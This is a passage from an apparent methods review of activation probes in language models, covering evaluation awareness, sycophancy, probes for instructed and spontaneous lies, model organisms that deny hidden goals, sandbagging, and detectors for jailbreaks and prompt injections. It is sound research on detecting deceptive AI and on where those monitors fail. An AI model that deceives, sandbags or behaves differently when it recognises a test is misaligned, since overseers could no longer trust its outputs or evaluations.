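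Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two studies to wording, but this is less convincing. Both studies used the same 400 test prompts and describe a set of 203 contrastive items from the same line of work, apparently the same set, but their main analyses had no models in common. Chaudhary and colleagues also report in an appendix that awareness does not rise with size in Qwen 2.5, which agrees with Manek. The choice of models therefore seems a simpler explanation than the contrast pairs, though prompt formatting may contribute. Chaudhary and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template, the standard text around each message, than with two alternatives. Two of the released score files also seem to have their layers and test items swapped, and the sign of one published trend depends on which arrangement is correct.

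Manek also claimed that the best layer moves towards the start of the network as models grow. In Qwen 2.5, it was 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model but 2% of the way through the 14-billion-parameter model. Noël judges this claim "not identified" because resampling the test prompts moves the best layer a long way.

The early peak in the 14-billion-parameter model is doubtful for another reason. That model has 48 layers, so a depth of 2% is the first layer, and Manek recorded the input to each layer. The input to the first layer is a fixed vector for each token, regardless of the surrounding text. Manek built the direction at the answer token, a letter such as A or B. If the published description of the layer numbering is accurate, the direction there can only be a multiple of the difference between the vectors for the two letters, so it contains no information about evaluation.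 It still separated the test prompts with an AUROC of 0.754. Projecting every token in a prompt onto this direction and averaging the results amounts to a weighted word count, which probably separates the prompts because only one class consists of multiple-choice questions.

### Separating format from purpose

A better test set would include evaluation prompts that don't look like benchmarks and deployment prompts that do. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built one with four groups of prompts. Two groups form the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. The other two are user requests that a language model rewrote as benchmark questions, and opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, which serve as casual evaluation prompts.

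A linear classifier trained on the usual contrast in Llama 3.1 8B labelled 94.5% of user requests as evaluation when they were rewritten in the benchmark layout, and it labelled none of the casual evaluation prompts that way. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the classifier was responding to the layout.

Devbunova then trained a classifier on all four groups, so that layout no longer predicted the label. It labelled all of the casual evaluation prompts as evaluation, but only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. Devbunova concludes that the classifier learned the context, but the groups still differ in origin. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue is ordinary conversation, with little to show that it belongs to a test. A classifier that labels every such line as evaluation has probably learned to recognise MuTual. Testing on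 the held-out prompts could not detect this, because they came from the same four sources.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same four groups to test what models can report when asked. The best open model tested had an AUROC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, but no model exceeded 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance. In a separate experiment with rewritten prompts, probes of the models' activations kept an AUROC above 0.98 even where the models' own answers fell below chance. The models may retain a representation that they do not use when answering, or the rewriting may have left surface cues that a trained probe can still detect.

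### Matched pairs as a remedy

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* argues that careful contrast pairs and separate test data reduce the problem for its direction, which it extracts from 16 pairs. The two prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, and differ only in wording that indicates an evaluation or a real user. None of the pairs comes from the test datasets. On prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models.

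Matching keeps topic and length from entering the direction as consistent differences between the two sides of a pair, as they could if the pairs contrasted benchmark questions with chat messages. But the wording still differs, so matching cannot show that the direction would stay the same under another wording. Noël's contrasts were at least as closely matched, with identical task text, and their directions still changed with the framing. Separate test data cannot establish this stability either, since Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek also tested on prompts outside their contrast sets.

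The test data in the 16-pair study has the same weakness. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark and WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length, and even a direction built without those differences may happen to align with them. Its layer-by-layer results give some reason for concern. In several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the direction tended to rank the two kinds of prompt the wrong way round. In Nemotron3-49B it was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance afterwards, a pattern that a surface feature could easily produce.

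The study compared its direction with random vectors and concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness. Flipping the signs within its 16 pairs would give a closer comparison, because the resulting null directions would contain the same kinds of difference between prompts. Repeating the extraction with several other framings would show whether the result depends on phrases such as "AI evaluator".

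### Three kinds of sycophancy from three system prompts

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, applied a similar design to sycophancy. They proposed that a model may agree with someone out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and wrote a system prompt for each motive, describing a person who has it. A fourth prompt described a balanced, honest person. Gemma 2 9B processed 948 situations under each of the four prompts.

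Jain and colleagues found that linear classifiers identified the mode with 100% accuracy on held-out situations at every layer they tested, from layer 14 onwards. But each mode had a single system prompt, which appeared in every training and test example of that mode. Perfect accuracy therefore shows only that the activations reveal which of four fixed system prompts the model was given. Four system prompts on unrelated subjects would probably be as easy to tell apart. For some analyses, Jain and colleagues subtracted the activation under the balanced prompt from the activation for the same situation under each of the other prompts. This removes the effect of the situation but keeps the effect of the system prompt.

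They contrast this accuracy with how similar the model's responses look across conditions. A language model judging the text of a response picked the right condition out of five 57.8% of the time. The gap between the two accuracies is weak evidence of hidden modes, because the system prompt is in the model's context but not in the text the judge reads.

To rule out the system prompts as an explanation, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios without them, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. The trigger for warm agreement was a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, for flattery a chance of recognition or promotion, and for conflict avoidance an angry or threatening person. At layer 18, new classifiers distinguished the three modes correctly in 58 of 60 scenarios (96.7%).

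This result rules out the system prompts as the only source of separation. However, the labels describe the scenarios, not the model's responses, so the classifier may only be distinguishing scenarios about vulnerable people from those about promotions and threats. A classifier using word counts would have shown how much of the 96.7% requires the model's activations. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that regularities in the situation text may explain the separation.

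Transfer between the two datasets is a harder test. Classifiers trained with the system prompts and applied unchanged to the new scenarios were near chance at most layers, with 35% accuracy at layer 18 (chance is 33%). The system prompts shift all the activations by a large amount, which puts the new scenarios on the wrong side of the classifiers' boundaries. To remove that offset, Jain and colleagues standardised each dataset separately, subtracting its mean from every coordinate and dividing by its standard deviation. This raised accuracy to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22.

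The transfer result is the best evidence of the three, because the system prompts are absent from the test scenarios. Layer 22 was the best of six layers on the test data, and accuracy at the others ranged from 45% to 65%. Still, 49 correct answers out of 60 are far too many to attribute to choosing among six layers. The two datasets do have something in common besides the supposed modes:

| Mode | Described in the system prompt | Present in the test scenarios |
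|---|---|---|
| Warm agreement | Others who are upset or invested in their views; a need for reassurance | An emotionally invested person seeking reassurance |
| Flattery | Recognition, approval, belonging or opportunity | Recognition, promotion or belonging |
| Conflict avoidance | Backlash, disapproval, tension | Anger, retaliation, confrontation |

A classifier that had learned to detect reassurance, reward and threat would transfer even if there were no mode of sycophancy. The standardisation also needs a set of scenarios with a suitable mixture of modes, so the 81.7% does not measure how well the classifier would score a single conversation.

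A better test would use several differently worded system prompts for each mode. Researchers could leave out all the examples with one wording, train the classifier on the rest, and check whether it still identifies the mode in the examples they left out. Scenarios in which the model faces a threat but does not give in would then show whether the classifier detects the behaviour or only the threat that triggers it.

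### A small model as a baseline

Labels can also come from the model's behaviour. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), Jalal-Kamali gave Llama 3.3 70B 100 requests with a mildly inappropriate premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. A panel of other models classified 42 of the responses as requests for clarification and 58 as substantive answers. Llama was not instructed to do either, so a classifier cannot succeed by detecting a framing prompt.

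Jalal-Kamali trained linear classifiers on the activation at the last token of each request, before the model wrote anything, and chose the penalty on large weights by nested cross-validation. The classifiers' cross-validated balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, reached 0.87, against 0.5 for chance. From layer 16 onwards, classifiers trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on any of 200 shuffled versions.

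The request can still explain such a result. At that point the activation depends only on the prompt, so any information the classifier uses must come from the prompt. If ambiguous requests lead the model to ask questions, a classifier that detects ambiguity will predict the model's behaviour. To estimate this effect, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of classifier on the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses, and it reached 0.72.

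The small model's activations thus give about 60% of the larger model's advantage over chance. This is a stricter baseline than word counts, because even a small language model represents some of a request's meaning. If shuffled labels had been the only baseline, the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.87 would have looked like a finding about Llama 3.3 70B.

With 100 requests, the standard errors are roughly three to five percentage points, so the remaining gap of about 14 points is probably not due to chance. But some of it may not be specific to the model's decision because, as Jalal-Kamali notes, the larger model may represent the same request in more detail. A model of similar size from another developer would be a better baseline, especially if it asks for clarification on different requests. If its activations predicted Llama's behaviour equally well, the classifier would be detecting a property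 of the requests that any capable model represents.

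## Does a direction detect a form of the behaviour it was not built from?

A model can deceive by inventing a fact, leaving one out, exaggerating, or denying that it knows something. A direction built from some of these behaviour modes may not detect the others. To find out, a researcher can leave out one mode at a time:

1. Set aside every example of one mode.
2. Build the direction from the other modes, and choose the layer using only them.
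3. Score the omitted mode's examples with that direction and compute the AUROC.
4. Build another direction from the omitted mode itself and score held-out examples of that mode.
5. Repeat for each mode.

If the mode's own direction also scores near chance in step 4, the activations may contain no linear trace of that mode, or the labels may be wrong. If it scores well but the direction from the other modes fails, the activations separate the mode's examples along a different direction.

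Testing a probe on a new topic does not show whether it detects a new form of the behaviour. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie probe trained on one of three subjects (geography, science or history) and tested on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six pairs of training and test subjects. But the lies in every subject came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned the template, as the paper acknowledges. The paper suggests holding out a whole format of deception as a stricter test.

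### Why a pooled direction hides the failure

Suppose there are K modes, and let u₁, …, u_K be their mean differences, each scaled to length 1. Suppose also that any two of them have the same cosine r and that all modes contribute equally. The pooled direction is then proportional to their sum, s. For any mode k,

uₖ·s = 1 + (K − 1)r,

where the 1 is the mode's product with itself. The length of s is √(K(1 + (K − 1)r)), so the cosine between the pooled direction and each mode's own direction is

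√((1 + (K − 1)r) / K).

Leaving mode k out removes the 1. The remaining sum has a product of (K − 1)r with uₖ and a length of √((K − 1)(1 + (K − 2)r)), which gives a cosine of

r √((K − 1) / (1 + (K − 2)r)).

This is the same inflation that occurs when a single pair is scored with a direction it helped to build. Holding out individual items does not remove it, because other items of the same mode still contribute to the direction.

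The table shows the effect for four modes. Its AUROCs are calculated from cosines, assuming that each mode shifts its examples by four standard deviations and that the noise is equal in all directions. A mode's own direction would then have an AUROC of 0.998.

| Cosine between modes | Pooled: cosine | Pooled: AUROC | Mode left out: cosine | Mode left out: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
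| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | 0.32 | 0.81 | −0.45 | 0.10 |

If the four modes have nothing in common (a cosine of 0), the pooled direction still has an AUROC of 0.92 on each of them. A researcher who saw this result on all four would probably conclude that a general deception direction exists. If the modes partly oppose one another, the pooled direction's AUROC is still 0.81, but a direction built from three of the modes ranks the fourth's examples almost exactly backwards.

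An average over examples can hide even more. Suppose two unrelated modes supply 90% and 10% of the examples. Under the same assumptions, the pooled direction has an AUROC of about 0.62 on the rarer mode, but the average AUROC weighted by number of examples is 0.96.

The problem shrinks as modes are added, because both cosines approach √r. With 28 modes and r = 0.2, they are 0.48 and 0.42. If the modes share something, a direction from 27 modes should also transfer better to a new mode than one from three modes (0.42 versus 0.29).

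Cosines between modes need a baseline, because noise makes two estimated directions look more different than they are. In the earlier example with 100 pairs and 4,096 noisy coordinates, two directions from separate sets of pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.09 even if both sets showed the same mode. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studies how models represent questions that lack needed information, and it therefore compares the angles between domains with the angles between directions from two halves of the same dataset. Plain cosine also gives coordinates that hardly vary the same weight as the others, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that a cosine weighted by the data's covariance predicted transfer much better.

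### From instructed to spontaneous deception

It is easy to get training examples by telling a model to lie, but most lies worth detecting are ones nobody asked for. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on the first kind of lie detects the second. They trained a linear classifier on honesty pairs like those of Zou and colleagues (the same factual statement after opposite instructions), but left out the last five tokens of each statement so the classifier could not rely on whether the finished statement was true.

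The classifier had an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealed insider trading and *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. This is good evidence of transfer, since these scenarios look nothing like short factual statements. But *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes later work in which such classifiers also flagged fiction and role-play. They may therefore be detecting something broader than deception, such as a departure from plain factual reporting.

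Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the experiment in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered one of the headline figures, the share of lies detected in a role-playing dataset, from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested transfer between the two kinds of deception, in both directions, in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt gave the model a scenario and a true fact, and asked about the fact. In the instructed setting, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous setting, the scenario contained only an incentive to deceive, and a language model judged what Llama had done in each response. One set of classifiers separated honest from deceptive responses, and another separated honesty,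 fabrication and omission.

| Trained on → tested on | Honest or deceptive (AUROC) | Fabrication correct | Omission correct | Honesty correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed → instructed | 1.000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous → spontaneous | 0.981 | 93% | 77% | 95% |
| Spontaneous → instructed | 0.999 | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Instructed → spontaneous | 0.918 | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |

Classifiers trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly, while those trained on instructed deception did worse. This is probably because a classifier can separate the instructed examples by detecting the instruction, which the spontaneous examples do not contain. Luikham similarly suggests that the judge's noisier labels made the spontaneous classifiers rely less on features specific to one setting.

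The scenario alone does not explain the spontaneous result. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a classifier trained on spontaneous examples had an AUROC of only 0.604 on other spontaneous examples.

A misplaced boundary may partly explain the 16% and 39% in the bottom row, which look like a complete failure to transfer. The classifier labelled nearly every honest response correctly, so it probably labelled much of the spontaneous deception honest too. Jain and colleagues had to correct the same kind of offset between their two datasets. The offset doesn't affect the AUROC of 0.918, although that figure comes from the best combination of token positions that Luikham tried.

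The difference-of-means directions from the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. In the simple model used for the table of four modes, a cosine of 0.5 would lower an AUROC of 0.98 only to about 0.85. So the two settings seem to share a substantial component, at least in the language model tested and in scenarios that all came from GPT-5 mini. But Luikham did not leave out either mode, so the experiment does not show whether a direction built from fabrication alone would detect omission.

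### One probe or many?

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a better instruction could produce a universal deception probe. They used Claude to write pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. They added seven control pairs about harmless behaviour and 34 pairs that expressed general honesty and dishonesty in different ways. They then trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on ten deception datasets.

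The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer, 2.5% for the factual statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

The variance figures do not establish Natarajan and colleagues' conclusion that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The honest and dishonest training examples differ only in the instruction, so changing it would matter just as much if the probes were responding to its wording. Noël's directions for evaluation awareness also changed greatly with the framing prompt, even though every prompt was about the same concept.

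| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 typed probes for each dataset | 0.797 |

The best single probe improved on the generic probe by 0.032, and choosing the best probe for each dataset improved on the generic probe by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe using the same data on which they report its score. To check how much of the gain was luck, they also picked the best probe on half of a dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The same probe came first on both halves 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The best probe therefore does differ between datasets, but this does not show that it matches the type of deception in each dataset.

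Natarajan and colleagues tested this more directly on synthetic data, generating a dataset for each of the 16 types with instructions worded differently from the training ones. The matching probe ranked in the top three for its type in eight of the 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe in 12. This is real but uneven evidence for distinct modes. Some of the matching probes' advantage may come from shared vocabulary, since two prompts about forgery will have words in common even when carefully reworded.

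The scores also suggest fewer than 16 distinct modes. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were closely correlated with one another (0.84 to 0.97). The deception probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeiting.

Even the matched probes did much worse than probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest, which had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. On questions from the MASK benchmark where the model knows the answer but is under pressure to lie, the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, and the best matched probe reached 0.697.

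### Denials and hidden goals

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contains several kinds of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on other data and tested them on four of the benchmark's subsets. The table gives results from about two thirds of the way through the network. The last column is for a probe that was trained on half of the same subset and reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive.

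| What the lie is about | Transferred linear probe | Probe from the same subset |
|---|---|---|
| The model's identity, after an instruction to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| A secret about the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether the model knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The transferred scores average slightly below 0.5 but vary widely. An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe ranks the examples almost backwards, so its direction responds strongly to something that differs between honest and deceptive answers. The lies in this subset are denials of knowledge, which read much like refusals. A probe that gives refusals low scores would produce this result, though other explanations are possible.

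A direction can also fail to transfer because the labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the multiple-choice subset for Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies. If the marked answer is wrong, a model that chooses a different one may be telling the truth.

Labels are a particular problem for *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to have some flaw. A model trained to deny a hidden goal is only lying if it believes it has the goal. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 organisms that reason about their hidden behaviour before denying it, and kept only responses whose written reasoning showed this belief. When they tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method on these models, its median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on lies that models were instructed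 to tell.

The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so much of the drop to 0.52 comes from a threshold that no longer fits. The direction still ranks lies above honest answers more often than not.

To test whether the fine-tuning or the type of lie caused the poor performance, Cooney and colleagues recreated the organisms that hide the user's gender by using instructions instead of training. The method did badly on these too, which suggests that the type of lie was the cause. Another probe, trained on the model's answer to "did you lie?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed versions but 0.65 on the trained ones, so its lower score is more likely an effect of training.

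*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) had more success. Its training set contains 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of them include a statement that contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. The researchers tested the resulting probes on eight organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. After each denial, they asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". One probe, a small transformer that reads several layers and tokens, had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two about gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately fails at maths.

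One pair of organisms makes the test especially strict. Both deny having the same goal, but only one of them has it. The probe therefore reads essentially the same text in both cases, and no surface cue in the denial could separate the lie from the honest answer. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

The improvement may not come from the variety of the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues showed that more data improved the detection of sabotage by AI agents, but each of their smaller training sets drew equally on all 28 sources, so their result shows the effect of quantity rather than variety. When Cooney and colleagues gave Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe the more varied instructions from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, its median balanced accuracy over 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Simply comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the admission and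 the denial gave a median AUROC of 0.913 on the eight organisms, against 0.908 for the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the organism with an AUROC of 0.63 may not believe that it underperforms at maths. When they put an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The missing belief is a reasonable explanation, and they support it with a separate method for interpreting activations. Independent support is needed because if researchers blamed every failure on a missing belief, no result could count against a probe. Cooney and colleagues describe a related circularity, since proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection.

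### Probes in persona coordinates

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) tried to improve transfer by restricting what a probe can learn. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), as seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower), and as its default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and computed the principal components of those averages. Then they trained ordinary probes using only each activation's position along the first three components.

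Across five deception datasets, this improved transfer for most combinations of training and test data. The largest gains came where probes on the full activations transferred poorly. Performance fell for some combinations that already worked well, and for some tests where the training and test data came from the same dataset. Mahadik and Skapars found a broadly similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter model and for sycophancy.

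The gains may not all be due to personas. The ordinary probes had thousands of weights and between 84 and 599 training examples, so they could easily learn quirks of a dataset. A probe with three inputs is much less able to do so. Random subspaces and principal components of the datasets themselves are therefore the right comparisons, and Mahadik and Skapars include both for a combined set of deceptive and sycophantic personas.

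The five sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, with good transfer within each cluster and poor transfer between them. The clusters may reflect two modes of sycophancy, which would be relevant to the three motives that Jain and colleagues proposed, but the evidence is weak. Three of the five datasets come from one benchmark, and the test sets have only 22 to 40 examples. With 20 examples per class, an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

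### Leaving out whole datasets of malicious prompts

Detectors for malicious prompts allow a larger test because many public datasets exist. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 of them, for a total of 105,000 prompts. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, *jailbreaks* meant to get around a model's safety training, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails. Fomin trained linear classifiers on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out.

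In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets left out. In three other models, it fell by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

Part of the explanation is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can therefore label a prompt harmless just by recognising that it came from, say, a collection of company emails. Another linear classifier identified the correct dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But leaving a dataset out of training also lowered accuracy by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of both classes, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop.

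The overall AUROC calls for some caution because it pools scores from different classifiers. Accuracy fell unevenly across individual datasets, from 97.9% to 96.7% on one and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. A classifier for Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at AI agents that use tools, while the equivalent classifier for Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

Fomin also tried to remove the information that identifies each dataset. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify attacks, so deleting it can make attacks harder to detect. Six other standard remedies, such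 as reweighting the examples, changed average accuracy by less than two points.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, extended the test to 29 datasets and five types of probe, from a linear classifier on one token to networks that read the whole prompt. In ordinary cross-validation, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. When they held out whole datasets, the average AUROC of the five types was between 0.81 and 0.92 on the seven datasets with both classes. Overall accuracy ranged only from 77.5% to 82.1% across types, but each type's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points across held-out datasets.

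Two of the datasets, InjecAgent and xLAM, show why the type of probe mattered so little. Both involve tool use, but InjecAgent contains only attacks and xLAM contains only harmless requests.

| Probe | InjecAgent: attacks caught | xLAM: harmless requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token | 100% | 7% |
| MultiMax, whole prompt | 7% | 99.9% |

The linear probe flagged nearly everything in this format, and the more complex probe flagged almost nothing. On InjecAgent alone, the linear probe would look perfect. On the two together, each probe was right slightly more than half the time. David and colleagues conclude that such probes learn a mixture of intent and the surface features that accompany it in the training data.

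### A spurious cue or several representations?

A direction can fail to detect a new form of the behaviour because it relies on a cue that only the original examples contained. Better training data might fix this. It can also fail because the model represents the two forms differently. In that case, the direction is valid for the form it was built from but its name is too broad, and detecting the whole behaviour requires several directions.

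In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to show that role-playing activations already contain a direction usable for detecting sandbagging. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on role-playing scenarios had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, while one trained on sandbagging itself had 0.869. They then searched the 100 largest principal components of the role-playing activations for a small set on which a probe trained only on role-playing would do well on sandbagging. With about 14 components, the probe reached 0.832.

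A direction from role-playing could detect sandbagging once the distracting components were removed. This supports the spurious-cue explanation less than it seems to, because the search used sandbagging labels and could succeed even if the two datasets had nothing in common. About half of the 100 components would push role-playing and sandbagging scores the same way by chance, and a search that picks 14 of those will find a direction that separates sandbagging. Testing on held-out sandbagging examples doesn't prevent this, because they come from the same dataset. Repeating the search with shuffled role-playing labels would show how much of the 0.832 arises this way.

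A version without sandbagging labels is more convincing. Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe each component and judge whether it would generalise, then trained on the 19 components it rated highest. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that conceal insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Much of the original failure on insider trading therefore came from cues specific to role-playing, while most of the failure on sandbagging remains unexplained.

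Cosines between datasets cannot answer the question either. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that the difference-of-means directions for false answers were nearly orthogonal across datasets. They compared these cosines with those within datasets and took the result as a sign that each type of hallucination has its own geometry. High agreement within a dataset rules out noise, but not an artefact of the dataset, which would be just as consistent, as the effect of Noël's framing prompts was.

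To separate the explanations, a researcher needs at least two independent sources for each mode:

| Test examples | If the direction follows a cue in its source | If each mode has its own representation |
|---|---|---|
| Same mode, same source | High | High |
| Same mode, new source | Low | High |
| New mode, same source | High, if the cue is still there | Low |

Removing known cues makes the comparison less confounded. *Knowing When Not to Answer* subtracts the part of each activation that can be predicted from the text's word frequencies, fitting that prediction on training data only. It also fixed its decision rules before running the analyses, which matters because almost any pattern of failures can be explained afterwards by dividing a behaviour into enough modes.

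The malicious-prompt datasets come fairly close to this design, and the results on them favour the cue explanation. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests. When Fomin left AdvBench out of training, the classifier caught 91% of its prompts, but when he left out HarmBench, it caught only 43%, even though the training data included AdvBench. A missing mode does not easily explain the lower figure, though AdvBench supplied only 520 prompts and HarmBench may contain kinds of request that AdvBench lacks.

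The evidence for deception is more mixed. The cosine of about 0.5 between the directions for instructed and spontaneous lies suggests a common component, as does the transfer to model organisms that deny hidden goals. The reversed scores on denials of hazardous knowledge suggest that a cue can outweigh this component. None of these studies tests several forms of deception with several independent sources for each, so success on insider trading doesn't establish that a probe also detects omissions or denials.

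## Is there one direction for truth?

Researchers have tested directions for truth more thoroughly than those for any other concept, and the claims have narrowed as the tests have become harder. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark argued that large language models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly. Part of their evidence was that directions found on one topic also worked on others.

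Some of that evidence has held up well. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared it with a floor, the score that a predictor reaches from simple features of the text without activations. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers scored 0.97 on whether statements translated Spanish words correctly. Chance was 0.5 and the floor was 0.49, so superficial cues do not explain the transfer.

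The training data contained both kinds of comparison, which matters because a true "larger than" statement puts the larger number first and a true "smaller than" statement puts it last. A cue based on this order that is learned from one kind therefore gives the wrong answer on the other. A text predictor trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.00 on "smaller than" statements. The probe for a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, and the probe for a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55.

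### Negated statements

Negation causes the same reversal. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in Australia" are both true. A probe that responds to whether the city is in the named country will rank plain statements correctly and negated ones backwards. Levinstein and Herrmann found that an early set of truth probes failed on negated statements. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation with two directions, a general truth direction g and a second direction q whose relation to truth flips when the statement is negated.

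Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

t·g + t·p·q.

The shift from false to true is 2(g + q) in plain statements and 2(g − q) in negated ones. The dot product of these two shifts is 4(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²). A difference-of-means direction from plain statements therefore scores false negated statements higher than true ones whenever q is longer than g. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, q cancels and the direction points along g.

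*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the test at every layer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on held-out plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. The lengths of q and g change in step with this. At layer 7, q explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and g about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and g dominated after that.

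A researcher who chose the earliest layer with near-perfect accuracy on held-out plain statements would have picked layer 4, where the probe misclassifies almost all negated statements.

Probes also have limits in the middle layers. At layer 25, the city probe still worked on conjunctions of two facts but did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Part of the reason is that the activations contain less information about whether these counting statements are true, since even a probe trained on them had an AUROC of only 0.82 on held-out ones. Similarly, probes trained on equations with one operation did worse on equations with two, and worse still with three. But at the same layer, the one-operation probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of statement about cities. Equations and statements about cities share very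 little wording, so this is good evidence that the model represents the truth of both in a similar way, as long as it can judge them in one or two steps.

Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the probe directions, and at some layers probes trained without the question did much worse on activations recorded with it. Probes trained under differently worded questions were similar to one another, so asking for a judgement seems to change the directions more than the wording of the question does.

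### From one dataset to forty-one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether more varied training data would produce a direction that works everywhere. They first trained on TruthfulQA alone, as is usual, and then on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. They tested on eight datasets from three other kinds of task: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The table gives accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, where chance is 50%.

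| Method | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on the eight | Trained on 41 datasets, tested on the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3% | 54.4% | 69.2% |
| Difference of means | 77.1% | 50.7% | 70.5% |
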